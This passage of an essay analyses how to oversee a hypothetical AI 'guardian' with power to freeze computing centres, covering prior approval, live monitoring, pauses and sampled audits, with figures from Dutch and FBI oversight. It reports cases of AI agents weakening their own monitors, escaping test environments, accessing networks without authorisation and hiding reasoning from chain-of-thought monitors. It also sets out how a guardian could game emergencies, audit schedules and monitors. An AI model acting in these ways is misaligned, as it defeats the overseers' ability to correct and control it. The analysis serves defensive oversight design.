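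Defenders of prior authorisation reply that applicants know someone will read their requests, so they fix or drop the weak ones first and few are refused. The Dutch figures give this some support. The TIB classed more than a quarter of its refusals to the civilian service in 2025 as avoidable, for reasons such as missing information in the request. It partly blames the service's decision to do less internal legal checking. The service's own preparation evidently affected refusals, and the TIB noticed when that preparation got worse.

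But the prospect of scrutiny didn't prevent the errors in the Page applications. Fortune (2019) quotes the Inspector General as saying that three "hand-picked teams" made basic errors in a case that FBI officials expected to face close scrutiny eventually.

A 98% approval rate is consistent with both accounts. Giving the reviewers test requests with known faults and counting how many they catch could help tell the two apart. The defenders' argument is also weaker for an AI, because a guardian that expects someone to read its improper requests might drop them or might learn to write them better.

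### How many reviewers would it take?

The TIB had about 15 full-time posts in 2025. At 1,600 working hours a year per post, that is about 5.2 hours of staff time per request, including management and office work. The table applies this figure and the two from Utah to the guardian.

| Time per decision | All 100,000 decisions | 1,000 high-stakes decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes (median in the Utah study) | 5,000 hours, or about 3 people | 50 hours |
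| 12 minutes (average according to Utah's judiciary) | 20,000 hours, or 12 to 13 people | 200 hours |
| 5.2 hours (Dutch staff time per request) | 520,000 hours, or about 325 people | 5,200 hours, or 3 to 4 people |

At the fastest rate, three people could therefore approve everything. But at 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read only 750 words in three minutes, which may cover the short fields of a decision record but not the guardian's reasoning. At the Dutch rate, the commission's annual budget would have to grow from €2.15 million to about €47 million. That might be a reasonable price for supervising a system with this much power. It would probably be harder to find 325 qualified reviewers and keep them alert when only one request in 5,000 is improper.

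If the mandate required approval only for 1,000 high-stakes decisions a year, such as freezes of more than 12 hours, three or four people could review them. But attacks can come at any hour, and keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock would take five or six people. Keeping a panel of three on duty would take 16 or 17.

The guardian could also try to avoid approval by splitting one long freeze into several short ones. To prevent this, the mandate should count the total length of repeated freezes of the same centre. The other 99,000 decisions would still go ahead without individual approval.

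### Approving a class of acts in advance

Reviewers could cover some of those decisions by approving a class of acts at once. For example, they might allow any freeze of up to six hours on a machine that two independent sensors had linked to an attack. They would have time to consider the rule carefully, and a program could then check whether each freeze met the rule's conditions.

Class approvals can lead to wider use of a power. Dutch intelligence services once had to justify each customer channel they sampled when exploring which internet traffic to intercept. A temporary law that took effect in 2024 removed that requirement and moved some other powers from prior approval to later review. The TIB reports that the services then explored more data streams, and more kinds of them. The law allowed this, but a class approval would give the guardian similar room to widen its use of a power.

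If the guardian is allowed but not required to freeze these machines, it can also choose which communities to protect. Requiring it to freeze them whenever the conditions are met would make any failure to act a breach that a program could detect. Reviewers could also leave freezes in the week before a vote out of the class and consider each one individually, instead of banning them outright.

### Certificates that name a purpose

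Engineers have proposed issuing narrow permissions to AI agents automatically. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes a signed token that an agent presents to a service. The token can list a spending limit, the allowed actions and the purpose of the transaction. The service checks the agent's request against these limits before acting.

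The certificates in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* are based on what the user asked for. If the user wants a summary of this month's records, the certificate allows the agent to read and summarise those records until a set time. The system then hides the tool for exporting records, even if the agent's general permissions include it. Each step of a task gets its own certificate, so permission to look for duplicate records does not include permission to delete them.

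The researchers tested the system with three language models. In 198 trials involving an attack or an ambiguous request, it accepted 40 drafts of actions that went beyond the request but carried out none of them. It also completed none of the 108 ordinary tasks without review, and only 36 of them produced a draft that a person could approve. In a separate test, the models identified the right type of action in 73% to 85% of cases but the right resources in only 18% to 58%. A certificate for the guardian might therefore correctly allow a freeze but name the wrong machines.

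The guardian also has no user whose request could define its task. If it declared its own purpose, the certificate would show only that it had declared one. Someone else would have to supply the request, perhaps a community reporting that it was under attack.

Even then, there would be what Surapani and colleagues call an "intent gap". A signed token proves that the holder of a key delegated authority, but not that a person intended the specific action that followed. They consider the gap especially serious when a person approves a broad goal and a chain of agents carries it out. A community that asked for protection might not have wanted the guardian to shut down a neighbour's computing centre just before a vote.

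### When the guardian cannot wait

If a reviewer took a week to decide whether to allow a 72-hour freeze, the period it was meant to cover would already be over. Dutch law has an emergency procedure for cases that can't wait. The minister gives permission orally and the service starts immediately, then submits a written request without delay. The TIB reviews the request while the operation is under way. If the TIB finds the permission unlawful, the service must destroy everything it collected.

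The services used this procedure for 2.9% of requests in 2025, down from 4.8% in 2024 and 5.7% in 2023. A case counts as urgent if the service has to use the power within seven days of learning that it needs to. The TIB found that the services had wrongly claimed urgency four times in 2025, down from 14 in 2024. It recorded the four violations but imposed no further consequences.

Under a seven-day rule, nearly all of the guardian's freezes would count as emergencies. Even with a stricter rule, the guardian could come to rely on the emergency exception without any improper purpose. If its training rewarded it for stopping attacks quickly, and emergency freezes started sooner, it might learn to describe more threats as urgent. A guardian with an improper purpose could also create an emergency by leaving an alert unread until there was no time to ask for approval. The time available for approval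 should therefore be counted from when the evidence reaches the guardian's systems, even if the guardian has not read it.

Refusing approval afterwards would also help a frozen community less than it helps someone under surveillance, because the Dutch services can destroy the data they collected, but nobody can give the community back the hours its machines were off. It would make sense to limit emergency freezes to about two hours and have them end automatically unless a reviewer extends them. A guardian that froze the centre two days before the vote would then have to claim 24 emergencies in a row to keep the machines off until voting opened. A two-hour freeze during voting could still do serious damage, so reviewers should be on duty throughout the vote and the guardian should have to ask them first.

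## What can monitoring during the act stop?

Live monitoring can catch a guardian departing from the plan it submitted for prior authorisation. Suppose a reviewer approves a 72-hour freeze of three machines to stop an attack. Inspectors clear all three at hour 10, but at hour 12 the guardian extends the freeze to the whole centre. The reviewer could not have foreseen this from the original request, but a monitor with the power to pause the freeze could step in at hour 12, 36 hours before voting opens.

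A monitor can prevent more harm when an act does its damage slowly. If raising an alarm and getting a response takes 30 minutes, less than 1% of a 72-hour freeze will have passed by then, but a quarter of a two-hour one. If the guardian deleted the community's list of voters, the damage would be complete within seconds, and a monitor could only report it.

### Who watches, and who can pause

The simplest design is to have a person watch each act. If the average act lasted ten hours, the guardian would have about 114 under way at any moment, and giving each its own watcher would take about 625 full-time staff. Only one act in 5,000 is improper, so the average watcher would spend about 19 minutes a year watching an improper act. Few people could stay alert in that job. Human monitoring makes more sense for a small number of acts, such as freezes just before a vote.

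Alternatively, an automated monitor can check every act and alert a person when something looks wrong. The act continues until that person stops it. A stricter version pauses the act automatically, and the person decides whether to resume it.

If monitoring only sends an alert, the guardian's action continues while the person decides, and the community's machines may stay off for no good reason. An automatic pause avoids that but puts at risk the people the guardian may have been protecting.

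### A thousand false alarms a year

A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 18 of the guardian's 20 improper acts and raise roughly 1,000 false alarms a year. That makes about 1,018 alarms, nearly three a day, and only one in 57 would be real.

A second stage of review can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a person checks each alarm against the full decision record and recognises 90% of the improper acts that reach this stage. The table shows the results if that person upholds 5% or 20% of the false alarms.

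| Stage | Improper acts still flagged | Proper acts still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated monitor alone | 18 | About 1,000 | 2% |
| After a reviewer who upholds 5% of false alarms | About 16 | About 50 | 24% |
| After a reviewer who upholds 20% of false alarms | About 16 | About 200 | 7% |

The 20% figure may be more realistic, because the proper acts that reach the reviewer already looked suspicious and so are harder to clear than an average act. The second stage also cannot catch the two improper acts that the monitor missed, and it misses about two more. But three or four people could examine all 1,018 alarms at the Dutch commission's 5.2 hours of staff time per case.

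OpenAI uses more stages. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, most activity first passes through activation probes, small classifiers that detect worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible, which produces more false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads what the probes flagged, and an investigating agent examines whatever still looks suspicious. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the agent's transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. A monitor of the guardian would need that last comparison most, because it uses evidence that the guardian did not write. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes similar designs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where a probe that takes little compute runs before a stronger model, but those systems are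 meant to detect misuse by people.

OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity its probes did not flag for review, because it is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Doing the same for the guardian would add nearly 5,000 reviews a year, and the sample would include one of the two missed acts about once every ten years.

The 90% and 1% rates are assumptions, and real rates are hard to find. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October account of its system gave no detection rates. In an earlier account, which SecurityBrief New Zealand covered, OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitors missed in real traffic.

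### Signs of purpose during a freeze

A monitor can compare the guardian's conduct with the purpose and plan in its decision record. It can detect some departures as they happen, although each could have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What the monitor sees | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Growing scope | The freeze spreads from three machines to the whole centre | The attack spread too |
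| Continuing after the goal is met | Inspectors clear the machines, but the guardian keeps them off | It is waiting for a second inspection |
| Unexplained targets | The guardian freezes the machine that holds the voter list, which no alert named | The attackers were using that machine to control the others |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives examples from agents used inside the company. One model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and started exploring other machines without a good reason, including some that belonged to other employees. In another case, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to Slack, but the model submitted them to a public GitHub page because the instructions for its benchmark task said to. A monitor could have detected the unapproved destination without knowing why the model chose it.

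The guardian could make itself easier to monitor by recording in advance when the freeze should end, for example "when inspectors have cleared all three machines". A program could then detect a freeze that continued past that point. The inspectors should report directly to the monitor, so the guardian cannot delay their findings.

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) goes further and makes an agent's authority depend on whether the evidence behind it still applies. The authority shrinks when the evidence stops applying and can recover if new evidence arrives. Each change in authority gets a new version number. In one example, a trading order is approved under version 41 and waits in a queue. The agent's trading limit then falls, which creates version 42, and the system rejects the order because its approval is out of date. An order to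 extend the freeze could lapse in the same way once the inspectors had reported. Shajari has tested the idea only in a trading prototype with a simulated broker.

The monitor also needs a rule for combining the signs. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) argues against adding them into one risk score. In an example from one vendor's documentation, a message with an 85% chance of being a request for login details scored only 0.38 because the other warning signs were absent, so it fell below the 0.6 threshold for quarantine. Similarly, a guardian that kept the machines off for days after the threat ended could get a low score because its alert was genuine and its target narrow. Letting any one serious sign raise an alarm would be safer, but it would cause more false alarms. If each of the three signs had a false alarm rate of 1%, together they could produce up to 3,000 false alarms a year.

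If an improper purpose produces none of the signs being monitored, no rule for combining those signs will catch it. For example, someone watching a single freeze would not notice that the guardian enforces the rules selectively. Zabolotnii's tests illustrate the general problem. Strict rules and a well-tuned score let through the same 16 of 62 faulty actions in cases that another AI had written independently, because both relied on detectors that missed those faults.

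### How OpenAI monitored its agents in 2026

OpenAI has published the most detail about monitoring agents as they work. In *OpenAI how we monitor internal coding agents*, one of its researchers says the company monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, could read everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought, and OpenAI sent more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. A reader asked whether a scheming model would decline to report itself. The researcher agreed that this was a concern and said OpenAI checked each sequence of actions several times with different monitors, including older models.

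Checking one action at a time can fail on long tasks. In July, OpenAI described a model that could work alone for very long periods and sometimes took a series of individually acceptable steps towards an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that assesses what outcome the whole sequence of actions is leading towards. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

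OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying earlier cases of misbehaviour. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to remember them better. A guardian might likewise lose track of the limits of a freeze on the third day without any hidden aim.

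OpenAI made its response to alerts stricter in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the most serious alerts go to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

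OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with its strengthened monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI improved the monitors after learning about the incident and no outsider has published a check of the result. In a more convincing live case in September, the monitors flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

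In both cases the agents crossed a clear boundary. A monitor would probably take longer to recognise that a permitted freeze had an improper purpose, and might need to read the guardian's reasoning.

A model's chain of thought may become less useful for monitoring as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought, which may in any case leave out what drove an act.

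OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Its other alignment evaluations favoured Astra too, so the model may well behave better. But a model could get fewer flags for the same behaviour if its written reasoning were less incriminating. If alarms about the guardian fell by half after an update, its reviewers would need to check whether the monitor's detection rate had fallen too.

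According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI keeps any training sample that a monitor flags and leaves the sample's reward unchanged, to avoid teaching its models to hide misconduct.

The monitor also needs protection. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI disclosed two incidents during coding tasks in October in which its agents weakened the system monitoring them. A guardian should have no power to change its monitor, and the people responsible for the monitor should regularly check that it is running and covers every act.

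### Making a pause stop the act

Pausing the guardian might not end the freeze, because if it has already sent the command, the machines may stay off until someone switches them on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that withdrawing an agent's authority can block future requests, but stopping a request already under way requires the cooperation of the service carrying it out. Whoever has the power to pause the guardian should therefore also have the power to order the computing centre to restart its machines.

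Today's agent software does not reliably stop when told to. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks, and none fully delivered what its pause, cancel and timeout controls imply. Five could hold an action until a person approved it, but in all five another action from the same task could take effect during the wait. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live AI models, though not in more ordinary test tasks, where the models performed their actions one at a time.

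Khan's solution is to route every action through a gate outside the agent's own software. The gate blocked all the violations he had measured, but it cannot stop an action that bypasses it. The custodians' receipts could serve as this gate for the guardian if custodians stopped issuing them during a pause.

The reviewer also needs to know whether a pause has worked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, withdraws the agent's credential and detects that the agent's program has exited. Even then, a message that the agent sent earlier may still be in a queue and take effect later. The paper's protocol must account for every route by which the withdrawn authority could still have an effect before it reports that none remains. If a route is still open, it reports that the work has not stopped.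 If evidence is missing, it reports the outcome as unknown, and it never treats a timeout as success.

Zhu and Wang's protocol can also let a copy of the guardian continue unrelated work, but only if that work has separate and still valid authority. If one copy were managing both the suspicious freeze and the defence of another community, withdrawing all its authority would leave that community exposed. They have tested the protocol on 17 small scenarios, without real outside services.

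Other people may also be acting on the guardian's orders. A network operator who blocked the centre's traffic at the guardian's request would keep blocking it until told to stop. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes notifying everyone who deals with an agent when its authority ends and recording when each notice arrived. A reviewer could then tell an operator who ignored the pause from one who had not yet heard about it.

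### Pausing the guardian during a real attack

About 1,000 of the 1,018 alarms would concern proper acts, many of them responses to real attacks. If every alarm caused a 30-minute pause, the guardian's targets would go unrestrained for about 500 hours a year. An attacker could also try to provoke a pause by making the guardian's response look suspicious.

Automatic pauses at the first alarm would interrupt about 56 proper acts for every improper one. They would do more good than harm only if pausing an improper act prevented, on average, more than about 56 times as much harm as pausing a proper act caused. If a reviewer checked each alarm before any pause and upheld 5% of the false ones, that ratio would fall to about three. But review takes time, and a freeze during voting does most of its damage quickly.

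A milder pause would reduce the harm from a mistake. At the first alarm, the monitor could stop the guardian from adding machines or extending the freeze, while leaving the three machines in the original alert switched off. The rest of the centre would come back on, so the vote could probably go ahead. A person would then decide whether to release the three machines. If the pause removed the guardian from an active defence, someone else would have to take over, so the mandate should name that person or body in advance.

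### When the reviewer does not answer

Reviewers will sometimes fail to answer an alarm, partly because there are so many false ones. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from alerting staff around the clock for all its workloads. Only alerts from its most advanced training runs can wake someone at any hour. Most other alerts go out during working hours, and alerts to staff about internal coding traffic are switched off. A guardian monitored this way could do a great deal at night before staff were alerted.

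Zabolotnii's rule is that missing the deadline for a required review leads to a delay or a stop, never to automatic approval. OpenAI is building a similar safeguard, which pauses the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. But Zabolotnii also warns that stopping by default can cause harm through delays and lost services. Stopping the guardian could deprive a community of its only defence.

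Either simple default for when reviewers don't respond would give someone a reason to keep them silent. If the freeze continued, a guardian with an improper purpose could act when reviewers were busy, or flood them with alarms. If the freeze ended, an attacker could cut the reviewers' communications and wait.

A better default would rely on evidence that neither of them controls. If nobody answered within 30 minutes, the freeze could shrink to machines that independent sensors still linked to an attack, and continue there only within limits that reviewers had approved in advance. Everything else would restart. This default would matter less if there were backup reviewers. If one reviewer missed 5% of alarms, about 51 a year would go unanswered. Adding a second with the same record would reduce that to two or three, provided that no single failure could stop both from answering.

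## What can an audit after the act find, and how many decisions must it sample?

Some improper freezes will get past prior authorisation and live monitoring. An audit after the act can't restore the hours the community lost, but the auditor has evidence that did not exist while the machines were off. By then, inspectors have examined the suspect machines, and the neighbouring community knows whether anyone kept probing its defences. The auditor can also check whether the guardian kept looking for the attackers, as it normally would if it had frozen the centre because of an attack. If it dropped the matter the day after the vote, the auditor should ask why.

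The auditor can also check the predictions in the decision record and compare the freeze with the guardian's response to similar threats, although threats that look alike in the records may have differed in important ways. Knowing the outcome can bias the verdict, so the auditor should judge the decision on the evidence available at the time and write down a verdict before reading what happened afterwards.

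### Do freezes cluster before votes?

Some abuses are visible only across many decisions. Suppose each community votes once a year, and auditors find that seven of the guardian's 100 long freezes last year fell in the week before a community's vote. That week is 1.9% of the year, so about two freezes should fall in it if their timing had nothing to do with votes.

The chance of exactly *k* such freezes out of *n* is

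*P*(*k*) = *C*(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here *p* is 0.019, *n* is 100, and *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* freezes from *n*. Adding up the results for seven or more gives about 0.3%, or roughly one year in 300.

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the freezes, but attackers might also prefer the week before a vote. If 5% of serious alerts fell in that week, the auditors should have expected five freezes, and seven or more would occur 23% of the time. These alerts must come from independent sensors. Otherwise, the guardian could justify extra freezes by raising extra alerts.

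Auditors can also overestimate their evidence. Seven freezes on one afternoon against the same group of attackers should count as closer to one event than to seven. If auditors tested 50 unrelated patterns and treated any result with less than a 1% probability of arising by chance as suspicious, an innocent guardian would fail at least one test about 40% of the time. Auditors should choose their main tests before they see the data, or check a surprising pattern against the next year's decisions.

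Even a sound result would not show which freezes were improper. About two of the seven would have fallen in that week anyway, so the auditors would need to replay all seven.

The test must also cover a narrow enough group of decisions. In the earlier example, 10 of the guardian's 20 improper decisions fell just before votes, along with about 1,000 proper ones. That 1,000 would typically vary by about 30 from year to year by chance, which would hide the 10 improper decisions. The test on long freezes worked because there were only 100 long freezes.

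### The chance of finding one improper act

A guardian that abuses its powers only occasionally may leave no pattern, so auditors have to examine the records of individual decisions. If they pick 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions at random, they have a 99% chance of missing any given improper decision. The chance of missing all 20 improper decisions is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so the auditors have only an 18% chance of reviewing even one.

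Reviewers may also open the right record and fail to recognise the problem. If *f* is the share of decisions they review, *d* is the detection rate and *K* is the number of improper acts, the chance of finding at least one is very close to

1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ᴷ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one of 20 improper acts, *f* × *d* must be about 0.139. Perfect reviewers would need to examine about 13,900 decisions. Reviewers who recognise only half of the improper acts they examine would need twice as many, about 27,800. The staffing figures below use the Dutch commission's 5.2 hours per case.

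| Decisions reviewed | Chance of at least one finding, perfect reviewers | The same, if reviewers recognise half | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 10% | 3 to 4 |
| 5,000 | 64% | 40% | About 16 |
| 13,900 | 95% | 76% | About 45 |
| 27,800 | 99.9% | 95% | About 90 |

Finding one improper act also takes far fewer reviews than finding them all. Perfect reviewers who examined 13,900 decisions would catch fewer than three of the 20 improper acts on average, and they would need to examine about 99,700 to have a 95% chance of catching every one. If reviewers instead wrongly flagged 1% of proper decisions, the 13,900 reviews would produce about 139 false alarms.

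A small random audit, even repeated every year, is slow to find rare abuse. If the guardian committed 20 improper acts a year, perfect reviewers who examined 1% of its decisions would need about 15 years to have a 95% chance of finding one. The same audit would find common abuse much sooner. If 300 decisions a year were improper, the reviewers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one in the first year.

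### What a clean audit proves

Suppose auditors review 1,000 randomly chosen decisions without error and find no improper acts. If the true rate of improper acts is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. More generally, after *n* clean reviews, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

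For 1,000 reviews, the limit is 0.3%, or 300 improper decisions a year, which is 15 times the number in the example. If reviewers recognise only half of the improper acts, the limit doubles to 0.6%. A guardian's developer could truthfully announce that an independent audit had found no abuse even if the audit had missed hundreds of cases.

These limits depend on the detection rate, which nobody knows in advance. Two teams could estimate it by reviewing the same decisions separately. Suppose the first team finds ten improper acts and the second finds eight, with four on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, which suggests that it detects 40% of improper acts. Its eight findings would then be 40% of the total, so the total would be 20. But if both teams believe the same false reasons, they will miss the same acts and the estimated total will be too low.

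### Choosing which decisions to review

Auditors who select decisions at random spend nearly all of their time on proper ones, many of them trivial. Other selection methods target decisions that are more likely to be improper or would do more harm if they were.

| Selection method | Main advantage | How improper acts can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Random: every decision has the same chance | Measures the overall rate and includes unfamiliar abuses | Rare acts usually fall outside the sample |
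| Stake-weighted: bigger decisions have a higher chance | Puts reviewers where mistakes would cost most | The guardian uses many small acts instead of one big one |
| Risk-scored: a program ranks decisions by warning signs | Finds familiar abuses cheaply | The guardian learns to avoid the signs |
| Complaint-triggered: someone affected asks for a review | Draws on local knowledge that auditors lack | The victims never learn what the guardian did |

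If eight of the 20 improper acts were among the guardian's 1,000 high-stakes decisions, auditors who reviewed all of those decisions would examine all eight. A random sample of the same size would include 0.2 improper acts on average. Complaints could work even better for finding improper freezes, because a community knows when its machines are off. They would help less when the guardian had noticed a community's attackers and ignored them.

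Even so, auditors have to choose some of the decisions they review at random. If they examined only decisions with high stakes or high risk scores, a run of clean results might mean either that the guardian had behaved well or that it had moved its abuses to decisions nobody examined.

If auditors review a random sample from every group, they can estimate the total number of improper acts by dividing the findings in each group by the share reviewed and adding the results. Suppose they review half of the 1,000 high-stakes decisions and find three improper acts, then review 1% of the other 99,000 and find one. The estimate is 3/0.5 + 1/0.01, or 106 improper acts. This is very rough because 100 of them come from a single finding, but auditors who skipped the low-stakes decisions would have estimated six.

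The random share must also be large enough to be useful. With only 200 random reviews, the auditors would have a 4% chance of including any of the 20 improper acts, and finding none would only put the overall rate of improper acts below about 1.5%.

### Keeping the sample unpredictable

If the guardian could predict which 1% of its decisions the auditors would examine, it could confine its abuses to the other 99%. The auditors' chance of finding an abuse would fall from 18% to zero, and their reports would look better.

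Audits of human officials are often fairly predictable. The US Congress's audit office (GAO, 2026) reports that the Justice Department visits each FBI field office about every four years and audits a sample of its national security assessments, an early type of inquiry. The FBI also relies on its staff to report their own breaches of the rules for assessments, and has acknowledged that this probably undercounts the breaches. A guardian with a hidden aim would have even less reason to report itself, and could time its abuses around any audit schedule it knew.

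The auditors should therefore draw the sample only after the guardian has acted and sent its decision record to the custodian. At the end of each week, several custodians could reveal random numbers they had fixed beforehand and kept secret. A program would combine these numbers with each record's hash and select the records whose results fell in the lowest 1% of possible values. The guardian could not have known the numbers when it acted. Anyone could rerun the calculation afterwards, so the auditors couldn't quietly skip an awkward case.

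Reviewing a fixed share of decisions is also better than reviewing a fixed number. If auditors always reviewed 1,000, a guardian could halve the chance that they reviewed any particular decision by splitting its work into twice as many.

### Dividing a fixed budget

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) treats auditing as a game between an organisation and someone who may break its rules. The organisation chooses how likely it is to inspect each possible target and how severely to punish violations. The violator knows these odds, but not which targets the organisation will inspect, and picks the most profitable target. Harsher punishment deters violations but also harms the organisation, so it has to find the best combination of inspection odds and punishment.

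A simplified version shows how the guardian's auditors might divide 1,000 reviews. In it, 1,000 of the guardian's 100,000 decisions are long freezes, instead of the 100 assumed earlier, and the other 99,000 are minor acts. The guardian gains 10 points from an unreviewed improper long freeze and 1 point from an unreviewed improper minor act. It loses 10 points if caught in either case, and reviewers recognise every improper act they examine. If *p* is the chance of review, the guardian's expected gain is 10 − 20*p* from an improper long freeze and 1 − 11*p* from an improper minor act.

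| How auditors spend 1,000 reviews | Expected gain from an improper long freeze | Expected gain from an improper minor act |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of every kind of decision | 9.8 | 0.89 |
| All 1,000 long freezes and nothing else | −10 | 1 |
| 453 long freezes and 547 minor acts | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The last division minimizes the guardian's gain from its best option. It includes minor acts because the guardian would otherwise switch to them.

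Deterring the guardian completely would take about 9,500 reviews, because auditors would have to examine half of the long freezes and one in 11 minor acts. If the penalty for getting caught were 100 points instead of 10, about 1,070 reviews would be enough. If there were no penalty, auditors would have to review every act to remove the incentive. An AI has no career or standing to lose, as DeBardeleben pointed out, so remedies would deter the guardian only if they took away something it was trying to achieve.

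The game also assumes that the violator weighs the odds of being caught. A guardian whose improper purpose was a tendency picked up in training might not respond to those odds at all. In that case, auditors should concentrate on finding the most harmful acts.

### Clearing routine cases in hospitals

Hospitals must audit huge numbers of accesses to patient records, most of them routine. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) proposed having a program first look for an ordinary explanation of each access. For example, if a patient had an appointment with a doctor, the hospital's database contains a good reason for that doctor to have opened the record.

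The program treats an explanation as a path through the database, in this case from the record to the patient, then to the appointment, and then to the doctor who opened the record. One template of this kind can explain thousands of accesses. The program found common templates without an administrator writing them. It also inferred which staff worked together, so it could explain why a nurse had opened the record of a colleague's patient.

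The method explained more than 94% of accesses in data from the University of Michigan Health System. If a similar program explained 94% of the guardian's decisions, 6,000 would remain unexplained. If all 20 improper acts were among these, auditors who reviewed 1,000 of them at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one.

That condition is the weak point, because a doctor with a genuine appointment may open a famous patient's record out of curiosity, and the program would still clear the access. Similarly, if a guardian abused its powers only during real attacks, all 20 improper acts could be cleared automatically, leaving none among the 6,000 for auditors to find.

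For this reason, reviewers should pick some decisions at random from those that were cleared. The explanations should also rely on data that the guardian cannot write, such as alerts from independent sensors or a request for help from the community under attack. A hospital appointment is a good explanation for why a doctor looked at a patient's record, partly because doctors usually make appointments for reasons other than to excuse looking.

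### How the FBI's searches are audited for purpose

The US government audits purpose on a much larger scale. Section 702 of its foreign surveillance law lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual court order. The data also includes messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and FBI staff can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address.

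According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), each search must meet three conditions. The searcher's purpose must be to retrieve foreign intelligence, they must have specific facts suggesting that the search will retrieve some, and they must design it to avoid bringing up unnecessary material.

For several years after the law took effect in 2008, Justice Department auditors found no significant problems. From about 2016 they found a growing number of improper searches, many by staff who had misunderstood the standard. Staff could also run many searches at once with a single justification, so one bad decision could cause thousands of breaches. The breaches the department reported in 2020 and 2021 included searches for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

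Until 2019, FBI staff did not have to write down why they were searching for an American, which made the audits harder. The FBI then introduced a menu of common reasons, with an option to write a different one. In 2021 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court doubted that picking from a menu amounted to a statement of facts, and the FBI began requiring staff to describe the specific facts in their own words. A guardian's decision record would need the same rule, because the guardian could otherwise pick "to prevent an attack" from a menu without recording the facts behind its decision.

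A 2024 law required an FBI lawyer or supervisor to approve every search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit each search within 180 days. The audit requirement was due to end by 20 April 2026, but the Inspector General wanted the department to keep reviewing every search.

The table shows what auditors found after the 2024 law took effect. Here "Americans" includes permanent residents and some organisations.

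| Searches reviewed | Number | Breaches of any rule | Breaches of the purpose condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded searches for Americans, April 2024 to April 2025 | About 9,089 | 127 (1.4%) | 0 |
| Random sample of other searches, May and June 2024 | 498 | 4 (0.8%) | 1 |
| Other searches at 18 field offices and one headquarters division | 10,667 | 149 (1.4%) | 43 |

Because the random sample is small, its 0.8% is consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2%.

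Of the 127 improper searches for Americans, 68 failed the three-part standard. Staff made typing errors in 37 of them, searched too broadly in 13 and lacked enough facts in 18. The other 59 broke procedural rules, mostly because staff had not obtained the required approval. All the breaches of the purpose condition were searches for junk mail, which have no intelligence purpose. One user ran 43 of these searches. The court has since approved rules that allow staff to find and label junk mail.

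The audits of FBI searches found almost no one with a sinister purpose. FBI staff may rarely have one, but the audits may also be poor at recognising it. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the auditors work from logs that the FBI supplies and have no independent access to its search systems. They can ask for more information and question the person who searched. Even so, a typing error is far easier to spot than a sinister purpose, because an employee who looked up a former partner and invented a plausible foreign connection might leave much the same log as someone doing their job.

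A related rule depends on what the searcher declares. Since 2024, staff have not been allowed to search the data solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. The search system asks for the purpose and blocks anyone who selects this one. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, reports 1,081 such searches for Americans in the year to November 2025, all to meet legal duties to preserve or disclose evidence. Auditors who checked samples found no others that staff had mislabelled. But before the ban, the Justice Department reported that the FBI had run no such searches for Americans over three months, and the court said this "strains credulity".

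### What changed over time

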